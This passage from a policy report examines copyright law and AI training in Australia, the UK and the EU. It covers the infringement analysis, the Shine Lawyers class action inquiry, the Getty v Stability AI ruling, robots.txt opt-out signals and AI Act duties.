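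Losing would be worse for AI companies than for the government. If the court held the exception invalid, a company that had trained a model in Australia could not use it as a defence and could face claims for the copies it had already made. Parliament could reduce this risk by including a clause, common in Australian legislation, that provides reasonable compensation if a court finds that the law takes property on unjust terms. The exception would then survive, and Parliament would have to specify in the bill whether taxpayers or the AI companies paid the compensation.

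## Whether training on Australian works already infringes copyright

How much Australian creators would lose from a new exception depends on which rights they can enforce now. A company that copies their work onto an Australian server without permission to train a commercial model probably infringes copyright. If it does the copying overseas, the Copyright Act 1968 does not apply to the training itself. A creator suing in Australia would then have to base the claim on what the company later brought into the country or what its model produced there. No Australian court has ruled on either situation.

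### Training on an Australian server

Suppose a company downloads the crime novel by Ruth Calder, the hypothetical Hobart author, to a server in Sydney and trains a chatbot on it. Calder has the exclusive right to reproduce the novel in "material form", which FB Rice explains includes any electronic storage, whether or not anyone can view or retrieve the text. The saved file and each cleaned or reformatted version are therefore reproductions. According to Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI training in Australia*, an Australian court would probably treat unauthorised copying of books for AI training as infringement.

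The company would need a defence. Dundas Lawyers' *Federal Gov rules out copyright text and data mining exception for AI* lists the main fair dealing purposes as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, news reporting and legal advice. Only research or study comes close to covering training, but the company is building a product to sell, and in 1990 the Federal Court held that a commercial press-clipping service could not rely on its customers' research to excuse its own copying. Even if training counted as research, the copying would have to be fair, and taking the whole of a novel that is on sale would count against the company. Fairbairn and Wolbers (2025) conclude in *AI copyright litigation in Australia* that none of the current exceptions would apply to training an AI tool.

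Two other provisions excuse temporary copies. One of them, section 43A of the *Copyright Act 1968* (AustLII), covers copies made while sending or receiving a communication, such as the copy a browser holds in memory while it displays a page. It might excuse the temporary copy a crawler makes when it fetches a page, but not the corpus the company then saves, because that copy is not temporary.

Section 43B looks more promising for AI companies. It covers a temporary reproduction "incidentally made as a necessary part of a technical process of using a copy", and during training each batch of text stays in memory only briefly. But the section, which AustLII also reproduces, has exclusions that defeat this argument in most cases:

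- The temporary copy must not come from an infringing copy. If the company saved Calder's novel without permission, no batch drawn from that file qualifies.
- It must not come from an overseas copy that would have infringed if the same person had made it in Australia. A company therefore cannot build a corpus in Virginia under American fair use and then rely on section 43B to train on it in Sydney.
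- The use of the work must not itself infringe copyright.

A company that trained directly from lawfully bought files would have a better argument, but it would still have to persuade a court that the copies were "incidental", even though feeding the text to the model is the whole purpose of the process.

Milicevic and Giles note that Australian courts have not yet applied either section to AI. That may explain why some lawyers are cautious. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2025), an Australian law firm, sees only a "reasonable argument" that unlicensed training infringes. The firm says a similar defence, in section 111B, protects activities such as a search engine's indexing and caching. However, a search engine sends readers to the original page, whereas people can use a model without visiting it.

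FB Rice adds that training may affect authors' moral rights, which include the right to be credited. Calder would keep these rights even if she had sold her copyright to a publisher.

### Training overseas and selling the model in Australia

Creators have had little chance to use this fairly strong position, because the best-known models come from other countries. Copyright is territorial, so American law would govern any copying of Calder's novel in Virginia, and the company could plead fair use if she sued there. Fairbairn and Wolbers expect Australian claimants to face the same problem as Getty Images, which dropped its English claim over Stability AI's training because it could not show that any of that training took place in the United Kingdom.

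Calder could instead argue that the company had imported an infringing product. Sections 37 and 102 of the Act apply to someone who brings an "article" into Australia to sell, hire out or distribute. The importer is liable if it knew, or should have known, that making the article in Australia would have infringed copyright. A court would have to imagine that the company had made its model in Sydney, where American fair use would be no defence. Parliament wrote these sections with goods such as CDs in mind, which leaves several points open:

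- **Whether a model is an article.** In *Universal Music Australia v Cooper* (2005), a Federal Court judge held that a downloaded recording was not, because the ordinary meaning of the word is a physical object. The Act now has a definition that includes electronic files, but it appears in the section on remedies and may not apply to imports.
- **Whether the model has to contain a copy of the work.** English law requires an imported article to be an "infringing copy", but section 37 does not use those words. Fairbairn and Wolbers think an Australian court could therefore read it more broadly. Stiel and colleagues expect much the same result as in England, where Getty lost.
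- **Whether copying the training data is part of "making" the model.** If it is not, the broader reading may not help Calder.
- **Whether anything crosses the border.** A developer that offers its weights for download is at least sending a file to Australia. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website receives only answers, while the weights stay overseas.

The wording of section 37 gives creators a real argument on the second point. The next subsection, on accessories, refers to something that "is or includes a copy of a work", so Parliament could have required a copy in the main rule too. But a court might well hesitate to extend a rule about imported goods to an entire industry, especially with a copyright bill on the way.

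Calder would have a simpler case if the model had memorised her novel. Anyone who copied its weights onto an Australian server would then be reproducing her book in Australia, and the broad definition of "material form" would help her answer the objection that the weights are only numbers. Companies must make such copies to run their models in Australian data centres, as Anthropic reportedly plans to do in Queensland. Even a data centre that does no training could therefore expose a company to some claims.

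But Calder would need evidence about her own book, and foreign rulings may not help her, because they depend on the model involved. An English judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures, and Getty has since appealed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A Munich court upheld claims that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics.

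An Australian court could also hear a claim about text that a chatbot produced for Australian users. Calder would have to show that the text closely resembled a substantial part of her novel and was derived from it. A short passage may be enough if it is original and important to the book. Fairbairn and Wolbers expect such claims to be hard to prove in large numbers, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A company might also argue that the claimant engineered the prompts to get an infringing answer. Courts may be reluctant to blame a developer for what its users request, particularly if the developer filters prompts. A claim about outputs would not help an author whose book improved the model but never reappears in its answers.

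### Evidence that developers used Australian works

The best evidence concerns books. The list of works in Anthropic's American settlement contains 482,460 books from two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded, one of which was LibGen. The Australian Society of Authors urged authors and illustrators to search the list and report what they found, so that it could work out how many Australians were affected. Sally Rippin found her books in LibGen, but that did not show which companies had downloaded them.

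An Australian title on the list is strong evidence that Anthropic obtained a copy of the book. It does not show which model, if any, was trained on the book, or that any copying took place in Australia. A missing title proves very little because, according to Mallesons' *Why are there no copyright class actions*, the list includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and Australian authors may have had no reason to register theirs.

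The evidence about songs is weaker. In June 2026 Alex Reisner of The Atlantic reported that he had found four music datasets circulating among AI developers, and the magazine let the public search them. Together they cover more than 21 million recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*. Michael West Media's *Aussie music stars sing out against big AI song scrape* (2026) traces the Australian songs to the two largest:

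- **Sleeping-DISCO-9M**, from a research group called Sleeping AI, covers 9.7 million tracks from YouTube, with lyrics from the website Genius.
- **LAION-DISCO-12M**, from the German group LAION, covers 12.3 million YouTube tracks.

Using The Atlantic's search tools, Paul Dempsey found the whole catalogue of his band, Something for Kate, and his solo songs. He said the contracts he had negotiated throughout his career were now "just rendered useless". Darren Hayes, formerly of Savage Garden, found everything he had recorded in 30 years. Novels by Thomas Keneally and Peter Carey also appeared in the search results.

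APRA AMCOS's *Songs from Midnight Oil, Cold Chisel, Sia & more stolen* (2026) said The Atlantic's tool showed exactly which tracks had been "fed into AI training systems". This goes further than the evidence, because The Atlantic cautioned that companies may leave out some works when they train a model. Finding a song in a dataset therefore does not prove that anyone trained on it. *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*, beSpacific's extract from Reisner's article, points out that developers keep their lists of recordings secret.

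A dataset may also contain no music. *The Atlantic created a searchable database of the music* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that three of the four datasets are lists of links, and that developers download the audio separately. Compiling a list of links does not reproduce a recording, so whoever downloads a song is most clearly responsible for copying it. Dempsey would need to know who that was and where their servers were.

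The search results still show that developers could easily obtain these songs, and they give musicians a reason to request specific companies' records. The news about Australian songs also had an immediate political effect, prompting the campaign behind the open letter of July 2026, according to AdNews.

### The class action Shine Lawyers is investigating

On 20 November 2026 Shine Lawyers, one of Australia's largest firms acting for claimants, opened an investigation into a possible class action over AI training, which Bansal says was reported as the country's first. The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright ‘theft’* (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic among the developers under investigation. Shine is examining whether they copied music, lyrics, recordings and visual art to train and operate their models, and whether authors also have a claim.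 "Our job is to find out whether Australian creators have a claim," said Craig Allsopp, its head of class actions, and the firm has not sued anyone.

Class actions work best when one ruling can settle thousands of similar claims. According to Mallesons, nobody has brought a copyright class action in Australia, largely because much of the evidence differs between claimants.

Each claimant has to prove ownership. Australia has no copyright register, and an author may have signed her rights over to a publisher or created the work for an employer. Even Getty, whose business is licensing pictures, could not prove that it owned some of the images in its English case. Book publishers and record labels usually have contracts to rely on, but a freelance illustrator with 20 years of commissions may not.

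The claimant must also prove that a particular company copied a substantial part of the work. Mallesons treats this as another question to be decided separately for each work, which is certainly true of outputs. Substantial copying should be easier to prove for training, because a developer that saves a whole novel has clearly copied a substantial part of it. If a company's records listed the files in its corpus, thousands of authors could use the same documents to prove copying.

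The biggest obstacle is where the copying took place, and those same records might show that it all happened overseas. In that case, Shine could still pursue claims over imports, memorised works and outputs, but each has the difficulties described above. The firm is interested in how companies "operate" their models as well as how they train them, which may help because copies made while a model is answering Australian users are more likely to be on Australian servers.

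Creators would then have to prove their losses. American law lets an owner who qualifies choose statutory damages of US$750 to US$30,000 per work, or up to US$150,000 for wilful infringement, without proving loss. Australian law has no such scale, but a court can award compensation or the infringer's profits, and it can add more for flagrant copying. If a creator cannot show lost sales, the court may instead estimate the fee a willing buyer and seller would have agreed.

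That fee could be very small. If 10,000 novelists won and the court valued a training licence at A$100 per book, they would share A$1 million, which might not cover their legal fees. They would receive US$7.5 million at the American minimum. Litigation funders, who pay for many class actions in return for a share of the proceeds, would want to know the likely fee before committing money. A court can also stop a case from continuing as a class action if the claims have too little in common.

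Another problem is that section 134 of the Copyright Act gives owners six years from an infringement to sue, so claims over copying done in 2020 were expiring during 2026. Filing a class action pauses this period for its members, but an investigation does not. The limit matters less for newer models, because each new copy of a work starts its own six-year period.

A payment scheme could help these claims or end them. The joint parliamentary committee reported four days after Shine began its investigation. In Recommendation 31, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for breaches. Bansal sees a tension between the two approaches, because a payment scheme is based on the idea that training can go ahead for a price, while a class action is based on the claim that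 it should not have happened without consent.

If Parliament applied the scheme only to future training, claims over past copying would survive. A court could use the scheme's rates to estimate a fair fee, which might help creators prove their losses, but a low rate would hold down the damages. The committee also recommended transparency about training data, which would make copying easier to prove.

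If the law instead released companies from past claims, it could end the case before trial. Cancelling an existing right to sue would raise the constitutional issue of just terms, so the government would probably have to offer creators something in return. The Melbourne lawyer Jessica Bell is also concerned that the reform could protect the companies creators most want to hold responsible, if established companies can keep selling models they have already trained while newcomers have to pay for the same material.

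The committee's recommendation refers to training in Australia, so a scheme that followed it closely would not pay creators for copying done overseas, which is their main complaint.

### First Nations knowledge outside copyright

A successful class action would still do little for some First Nations communities, because copyright does not protect much of their cultural knowledge. Morrow (2026) explains in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* that copyright law is designed for a fixed work created by one author at a particular moment. A community may instead hold a song or story collectively and change it as it is passed down through generations.

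APRA AMCOS found Yothu Yindi, Gurrumul and the Warumpi Band in the music datasets, and copyright protects their recordings like anyone else's. But if a recording includes a traditional song, a record company may own the copyright in the recording while the community has no copyright in the song. The company would then be paid for any licence and could decide whether to opt out. The community would have no say in licensing or opting out unless it had a contract with the company. A developer could also train on an anthropologist's written description of a ceremony, if the anthropologist had agreed or the copyright had expired, without infringing any right of the people whose ceremony it is.

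Australian courts have recognised these interests to a limited extent. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), a company had printed an Aboriginal artist's painting on fabric without permission. The Federal Court rejected the argument that his people, the Ganalbingu, shared ownership of the copyright. But it held that he owed them a duty to protect the sacred knowledge in the painting, and that they might have been able to take legal action themselves if he had failed to sue. The decision helps a community only if one of its artists owns the copyright.

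Morrow argues that using such material is more ethically fraught because it lacks copyright. Leah Flanagan of APRA AMCOS wants any reform to deal specifically with Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, which includes knowledge and traditions as well as individual works. Both September options assume there is a copyright owner who can license or protect the work. Where there is no such owner, a company may already train on the material in Australia without permission or payment, and rejecting a copyright exception does not change that.

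## The opt-out exception the United Kingdom proposed and set aside

Six months before David Pocock tabled Australia's two options, the British government withdrew its support for a similar idea. In December 2024 it had proposed letting AI companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless the rights holder opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers opposed the plan, and several of the largest AI companies wanted a different approach. In March 2026 ministers announced that they no longer had a preferred option, and by early December they had not chosen another.

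### The offer of December 2024

British law has had an exception for text and data mining since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. After consulting in 2021, the previous government decided to allow mining for any commercial purpose with no opt-out, as Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) recounts. It abandoned that plan after intense lobbying from the creative industries, according to Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*. When a Labour government opened a new consultation on 17 December 2024, it included an opt-out as a concession to creators.

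The consultation set out four options. The support figures come from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | What it would do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave copyright law as it is | 10% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright so that AI training always needs a licence | 81% |
| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | Lowest of the four |
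| 3 | Allow data mining for any purpose unless the owner opts out, and make developers more open about their sources | 3% |

The government preferred option 3. Pinsent Masons reports that the government worried AI companies would invest in other countries if every use needed a licence. The government also thought a broad exception was "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors".

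Under option 3, a developer could have copied a public web page, or an article it had paid to read, and trained a commercial model on it. A copyright owner who objected would have had to reserve their rights in a form that software could read. Lewis Silkin's *UK Government consultation copyright AI and the proposed opt out model* (2024) explains that the transparency measures were meant to help owners see and manage how developers used their work. The exception would have covered only copying for analysis, so publishing long passages of a novel through a chatbot could still have infringed copyright.

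### A compromise with few supporters

The government had received 11,520 responses when the consultation closed on 25 February 2025. Most came from rights holders and the creative industries. Many people sent or adapted template letters, and officials counted each letter as a separate response. The percentages therefore reflect how well creators had organised rather than British public opinion.

Many of the 81% of respondents who chose option 1 were content with copyright law itself and mainly wanted disclosure rules that would help them enforce it. About nine in ten respondents chose either option 0 or option 1, neither of which included a new exception.

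Creators objected to the opt-out. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said consent "must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group for individual creators, said opting out would be impossible for people with many works. The British Copyright Council argued that options 2 and 3 both failed the three-step test, and cited the WTO ruling on music in American bars.

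AI companies disagreed about the options. Google supported a modified version of option 3, with a separate exception for research. OpenAI wanted a simpler regime and said companies needed legal certainty "before investing billions of pounds" in infrastructure. Anthropic also argued for option 2, saying this would improve AI safety and make it possible to develop more advanced models in Britain.

Several developers thought an opt-out that worked well would defeat the purpose of the exception. If most publishers and record labels opted out, a company training in Britain would still need licences for the most valuable material. If opting out was difficult, most works would stay available by default, and option 3 would be almost the same as option 2. The UK Government could not predict which would happen.

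Rights holders and developers also disagreed about what an opt-out should apply to. Rights holders wanted it to cover a work wherever a copy appeared, while developers wanted a signal on a particular website that their crawlers could read when collecting a page. OpenAI warned that if owners could opt out at any time, it would have to recheck its data before every training run.

### The Lords' fight for disclosure

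Creators' strongest allies were in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led an effort to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that AI companies would have to disclose the copyright works they had used. The bill was mainly about how organisations share and use data, but it was passing through Parliament at the time. The disclosure duty would have helped creators whichever of the four options the government eventually chose.

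In May 2025 the House of Lords backed a disclosure amendment by 272 votes to 125. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove it, on the ground that it would cost public money. The Lords then sent back revised versions, and the Commons rejected those too. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) calls this exchange parliamentary "ping pong". The Lords, who can delay a bill but usually give way to the elected chamber, gave way in June.

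The Act contains no duty to disclose training data and does not change copyright law. Instead, as Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, explains, the two sides compromised on a report. The government had to publish:

- an economic impact assessment of the four options
- a report on how AI developers use copyright works, covering access to data, transparency, technical measures, licensing and enforcement

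Both were due within nine months of the Act's passage on 19 June 2025. Ministers also had to update Parliament in the meantime, which they did on 15 December in the UK Parliament's *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These requirements were much less than Kidron had wanted, but they stopped the government from leaving its proposal open indefinitely.

### What ministers announced in March 2026

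Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, published both documents on 18 March 2026, the deadline. In her written statement, the UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), she acknowledged that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out plan. "We have listened," she wrote, adding that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

This was a weaker commitment than Michelle Rowland's refusal in Australia five months earlier. Kendall withdrew her government's preference for one version but did not promise that it would never return. In the report, the government similarly proposed not to take option 2 forward "at this time".

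The report also raised the possibility of a narrower exception for science and research, or for public purposes such as finding harmful content online. Such an exception might let a laboratory analyse papers to discover a drug without letting a company copy songs to build a music generator. Many respondents had distinguished between analysing works and producing competing ones. A general-purpose model can do both, and the government had not worked out where the boundary would lie.

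Creators did not get option 1 either. The government proposed to develop best practice on transparency instead of legislating immediately, and to leave licensing to the market. It also declined to make models trained overseas comply with British copyright law before companies could offer them in Britain, because it feared that some developers would withdraw products, delay new ones or remove features.

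That fear gives AI companies bargaining power even if they never build a data centre in Britain. British businesses already rely on foreign models, and many start-ups build their products on them. A strict rule could hurt these users before it earned novelists any money.

Kendall promised four pieces of work:

- **Digital replicas:** a consultation in the summer on AI imitations of a person's voice or face
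- **Labelling:** a taskforce on labelling AI-generated material, with an interim report in the autumn
- **Creator control:** a review of the ways creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data
- **Independent creators:** a working group on whether government should help smaller creative organisations license their work

Only the last two dealt directly with AI training, and neither had a deadline. The statement also listed support for the AI industry that did not depend on changing copyright law, including £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit and £1 billion for publicly owned supercomputers.

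### An unanswered question about who is in charge

In its 15 May response to a House of Lords committee report, the government repeated that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026).

More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, which was enough to require a government response. On 27 August the government replied that it was considering what such a duty might involve, including what developers could reasonably provide, but it did not accept or reject the idea.

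The reply came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade. Before a government reorganisation in 2026, the culture and technology departments had led the policy jointly, according to their ministers' evidence to a committee, published by the UK Parliament. By September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office.

In *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview with the British authors' collecting society ALCS, Caroline Dinenage said the country was "no further forward than we were two years ago". Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, found early licensing deals encouraging but thought the government had left the industry to sort out the problem by itself.

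On 13 October she wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), asked which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. It also asked when the digital replicas consultation would begin, since summer had passed, and whether the labelling taskforce would still report in the autumn. Dinenage wanted a date for the review of creator control and asked what the government was doing to support collective licensing. She requested answers by 30 October, but the government does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

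### Getty Images v Stability AI

While ministers were reconsidering, the High Court had to decide how existing law applied to a model trained overseas. Getty Images, one of the world's largest picture libraries, had accused Stability AI of copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The court ruled on 4 November 2025.

Getty had dropped its main claim before then. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced. The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore never decided whether training a model in Britain without a licence infringes copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she had this recorded in the court's order.

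Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the finished model. Under British law, someone who imports or deals in an "infringing copy" can be liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because making the model involved copying Getty's photographs.

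Smith accepted part of the argument, ruling that an "article" did not have to be a physical object. It could include a model stored in the cloud, and downloading one could count as importing it. This helped rights holders, because otherwise a developer could have avoided the import rules by offering the model as a download instead of on a disc.

But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy. Training had adjusted the model's weights, but on the evidence those weights had never stored any of Getty's photographs. If a researcher downloads a thousand pirated novels and publishes a table of how often each word appears, the downloads are infringing copies, but the table is not a copy of any novel. On Smith's reading, Stable Diffusion was in a similar position, so she dismissed the claim. She did find Stability AI liable for a very limited trade mark infringement.

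The result could be different for a model that had memorised whole books. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues more broadly on appeal that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy at all. The statutory definition gives this argument some support because it refers to how someone made the article and does not mention its contents, but the word "copy" supports Smith's view.

Smith herself gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In her ruling, which the National Archives published as *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she said the appeal had a real prospect of success and that reasonable lawyers might disagree about the point. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons. It appears not to have ruled by early December.

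### What moved the government, and who gained from the delay

Creators made the opt-out politically difficult. Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a high-profile campaign by well-known figures, and Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the government's critics. Kendall cited their industry's opposition as the reason for the change.

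The uncertain benefits of an opt-out exception probably mattered as much to ministers as creators' opposition to it. That opposition does not explain why they chose nothing in its place, when 81% of respondents had asked for stronger copyright. The UK Government admitted that the exception might not decide where many companies trained their models, because they also consider energy costs, computing power and the law elsewhere. The companies with the most to invest had asked for a broader exception, so ministers would have angered creators without knowing whether the opt-out version would bring any investment.

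The delay has suited large AI companies fairly well. They can train in the United States and sell their models in Britain without disclosing which British works they used. They did not get legal certainty for training in Britain, but those that answered the consultation said they trained their main models elsewhere.

Smaller British developers have lost more. Many train existing models further on specialist material, such as court judgments or medical data. They often do this in Britain, where they may need licences, and they have less money to move the work overseas or hire lawyers. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, supported the broad exception partly because it thought the other options favoured big technology companies.

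During the delay, rights holders kept the right to refuse and were free to negotiate. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the consultation that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. Independent record labels had heard from very few developers. In June 2026 Getty announced a deal with OpenAI. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, describes it as a display agreement. The deal shows that OpenAI will pay for pictures without a new law, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would pay to train on them.

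Getty's appeal could change this balance without any action by ministers. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading of the law, a company that distributes a model in Britain could be liable for copying that took place in Virginia, even if the model contains none of the works. A company that kept its model on American servers might still avoid liability. Developers would nonetheless have a strong reason to ask Parliament for the exception that several of them declined to support in 2025.

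## The European Union's opt-out exception in practice

The kind of opt-out exception that British ministers set aside has been EU law since 2019. Lawmakers wrote the rule before chatbots were common, and for years few people tested it. By December 2026, German courts had ruled on it in two AI cases. An adviser to the EU's highest court had also concluded that it generally covers AI training, but the court itself had not yet ruled.

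### Who may copy under Articles 3 and 4

The 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out of it, and a contract that forbids the mining has no effect. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, for any purpose. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, explains in an opinion on generative AI that owners can opt out of Article 4 by reserving the right to authorise mining.

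Article 4 has three main conditions. The company must have lawful access to the work. It may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires, and the German version, reproduced in Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*, requires it to delete them afterwards. The owner must not have reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", which for works on the open web means in machine-readable form.

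A developer can have lawful access to a work without the owner's permission. In *The concept of lawful access and its implications for user freedoms*, the European Copyright Society points out that an exception removes the need for permission. A page that anyone can open is normally lawfully accessible, and so is a paywalled article for a company that has paid. If a developer took a novel from LibGen, a pirate library, Article 4 would probably not protect the developer even if the author had never opted out.

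The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits this definition fairly well, since a developer adjusts a model's weights to match patterns in text. Many creators reply that legislators meant to cover analysis, not machines that write competing articles. But the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026), from the German technology association Bitkom, also cites a 2023 statement by Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, that the exceptions apply to AI developers.

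Owners who do not opt out earn nothing. The European Copyright Society found this unsatisfactory and urged the Commission, which proposes EU laws, to look for a way to pay creators.

### One entry in a text file

Most opt-outs rely on a website's robots.txt file. Until recently, a site that objected to AI training had to name each company's crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and its list went out of date whenever a new crawler appeared.

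On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would honour a shared robots.txt signal on AI training. Anthropic submitted the technical draft for it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026), a guide from the German trade site KIberblick, a website owner writes one entry that names AI training as a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. The owner can then allow or forbid particular folders, so a newspaper could close its archive to AI training and leave its press releases open.

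The draft has limits that site owners could miss. A general instruction telling all crawlers to stay out does not count as an objection to training. The signal does not cover text a company has already collected, search, or the pages a chatbot looks up to answer a question. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will go further than the draft and apply the signal to some of those lookups in its chatbot, Gemini.

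Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google sometime that year. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises the change "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. Anthropic has begun the work but has not given a date.

The signal is not yet an official standard. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Alissa Cooper (2026) notes that anyone can submit such a draft and that an IETF group was already working on two others. She thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway, because companies this large have adopted it. She also regrets that it has no setting for search, because Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market, could have let sites accept search and refuse training in one step.

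Other systems compete with it. The law firm Garrigues describes one from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and another called RSL. The firm says such systems could standardise payment for crawling, and that whoever defines the vocabulary can end up setting the market's rules in practice.

None of this fixes the main weakness of robots.txt, which is that it applies to a website rather than to a work. A European photographer who blocks training on her own site has the same problem as Lena Marsh in the Australian example, whose pictures also appear on her clients' sites. A tag inside the image file stops helping once it is stripped out during an upload.

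A registry could attach the objection to the work itself, wherever the copies came from. *Key Issues* (2026), by the free-licensing organisation Creative Commons, calls for an EU registry and an agreed standard. It says that companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and that developers find it hard to determine a work's copyright status. Recognising photographs would be as difficult for an EU registry as for an Australian one.

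### How many sites opt out and how many crawlers obey

Enze Liu, Stefan Savage and colleagues found in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025) that more than 10% of the 100,000 most popular websites used robots.txt to explicitly bar AI crawlers. They also surveyed 203 professional artists, about 60% of whom had not heard of robots.txt. Many artists use website-building services that don't let them edit the file. A low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that the other owners are happy for companies to train on their work.

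Compliance depends on the kind of crawler. Liu and colleagues found that most of the large companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt, while many of the crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Taein Kim, Emily Wenger and colleagues at Duke University reached a similar conclusion in another 2025 study. They changed the robots.txt instructions on the university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to follow stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

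TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI bot access, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit gains if publishers are worried about these bots, and its customers are not typical of the web. The figure also includes both training crawlers and bots that fetch a page for a user, and some companies think robots.txt should not apply to the second kind.

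All these studies predate the shared signal, and they measure only visits to websites. A developer whose crawler obeys every instruction can still get a site's articles from an archive or a public dataset, and the site's logs will not record it.

### What the AI Act adds

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a copyright policy. The policy must include ways to identify and respect Article 4 opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. Law firm Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* says this requirement has put opt-outs "front and center" for model developers.

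Companies must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Commission's template asks them to name their large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. A national newspaper may well find its site there, but a novelist with a small website probably won't, and nobody can look up a particular book. The summary is a compromise between creators, who wanted a full list, and companies, which regard their data as a trade secret.

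A recital to the Act, one of its introductory explanations, states that the duty to have a policy applies wherever the training took place. If regulators can enforce that, a company that trains a model in Virginia has to respect European opt-outs before it sells the model in Paris. But a recital is not an operative rule, and this one is hard to reconcile with the territorial nature of copyright. Britain declined to adopt a rule of this kind in March 2026.

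A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the copyright chapter agree to:

- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
- stay out of known piracy sites and not bypass paywalls
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works
- give rights holders somewhere to send complaints

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

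On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, order a company to change its practices and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to a law simplifying some AI rules, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission's original proposal for that law did not change the copyright duties.

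Fines under the Act go into public funds, not to authors. Under the Act, the Commission is also not expected to check training data work by work, so an author who thinks a company ignored her opt-out still has to sue.

### Kneschke v LAION and the meaning of machine-readable

In 2021 the German non-profit LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website. LAION was building a list of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions for AI developers to train on, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade automated downloading. Kneschke sued LAION over the download.

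The photographer Robert Kneschke lost his copyright case against LAION in Hamburg in September 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception, which has no opt-out. But the judges suggested that an opt-out written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable if software could understand it. That worried developers, because it would have made almost any website's terms a possible opt-out.

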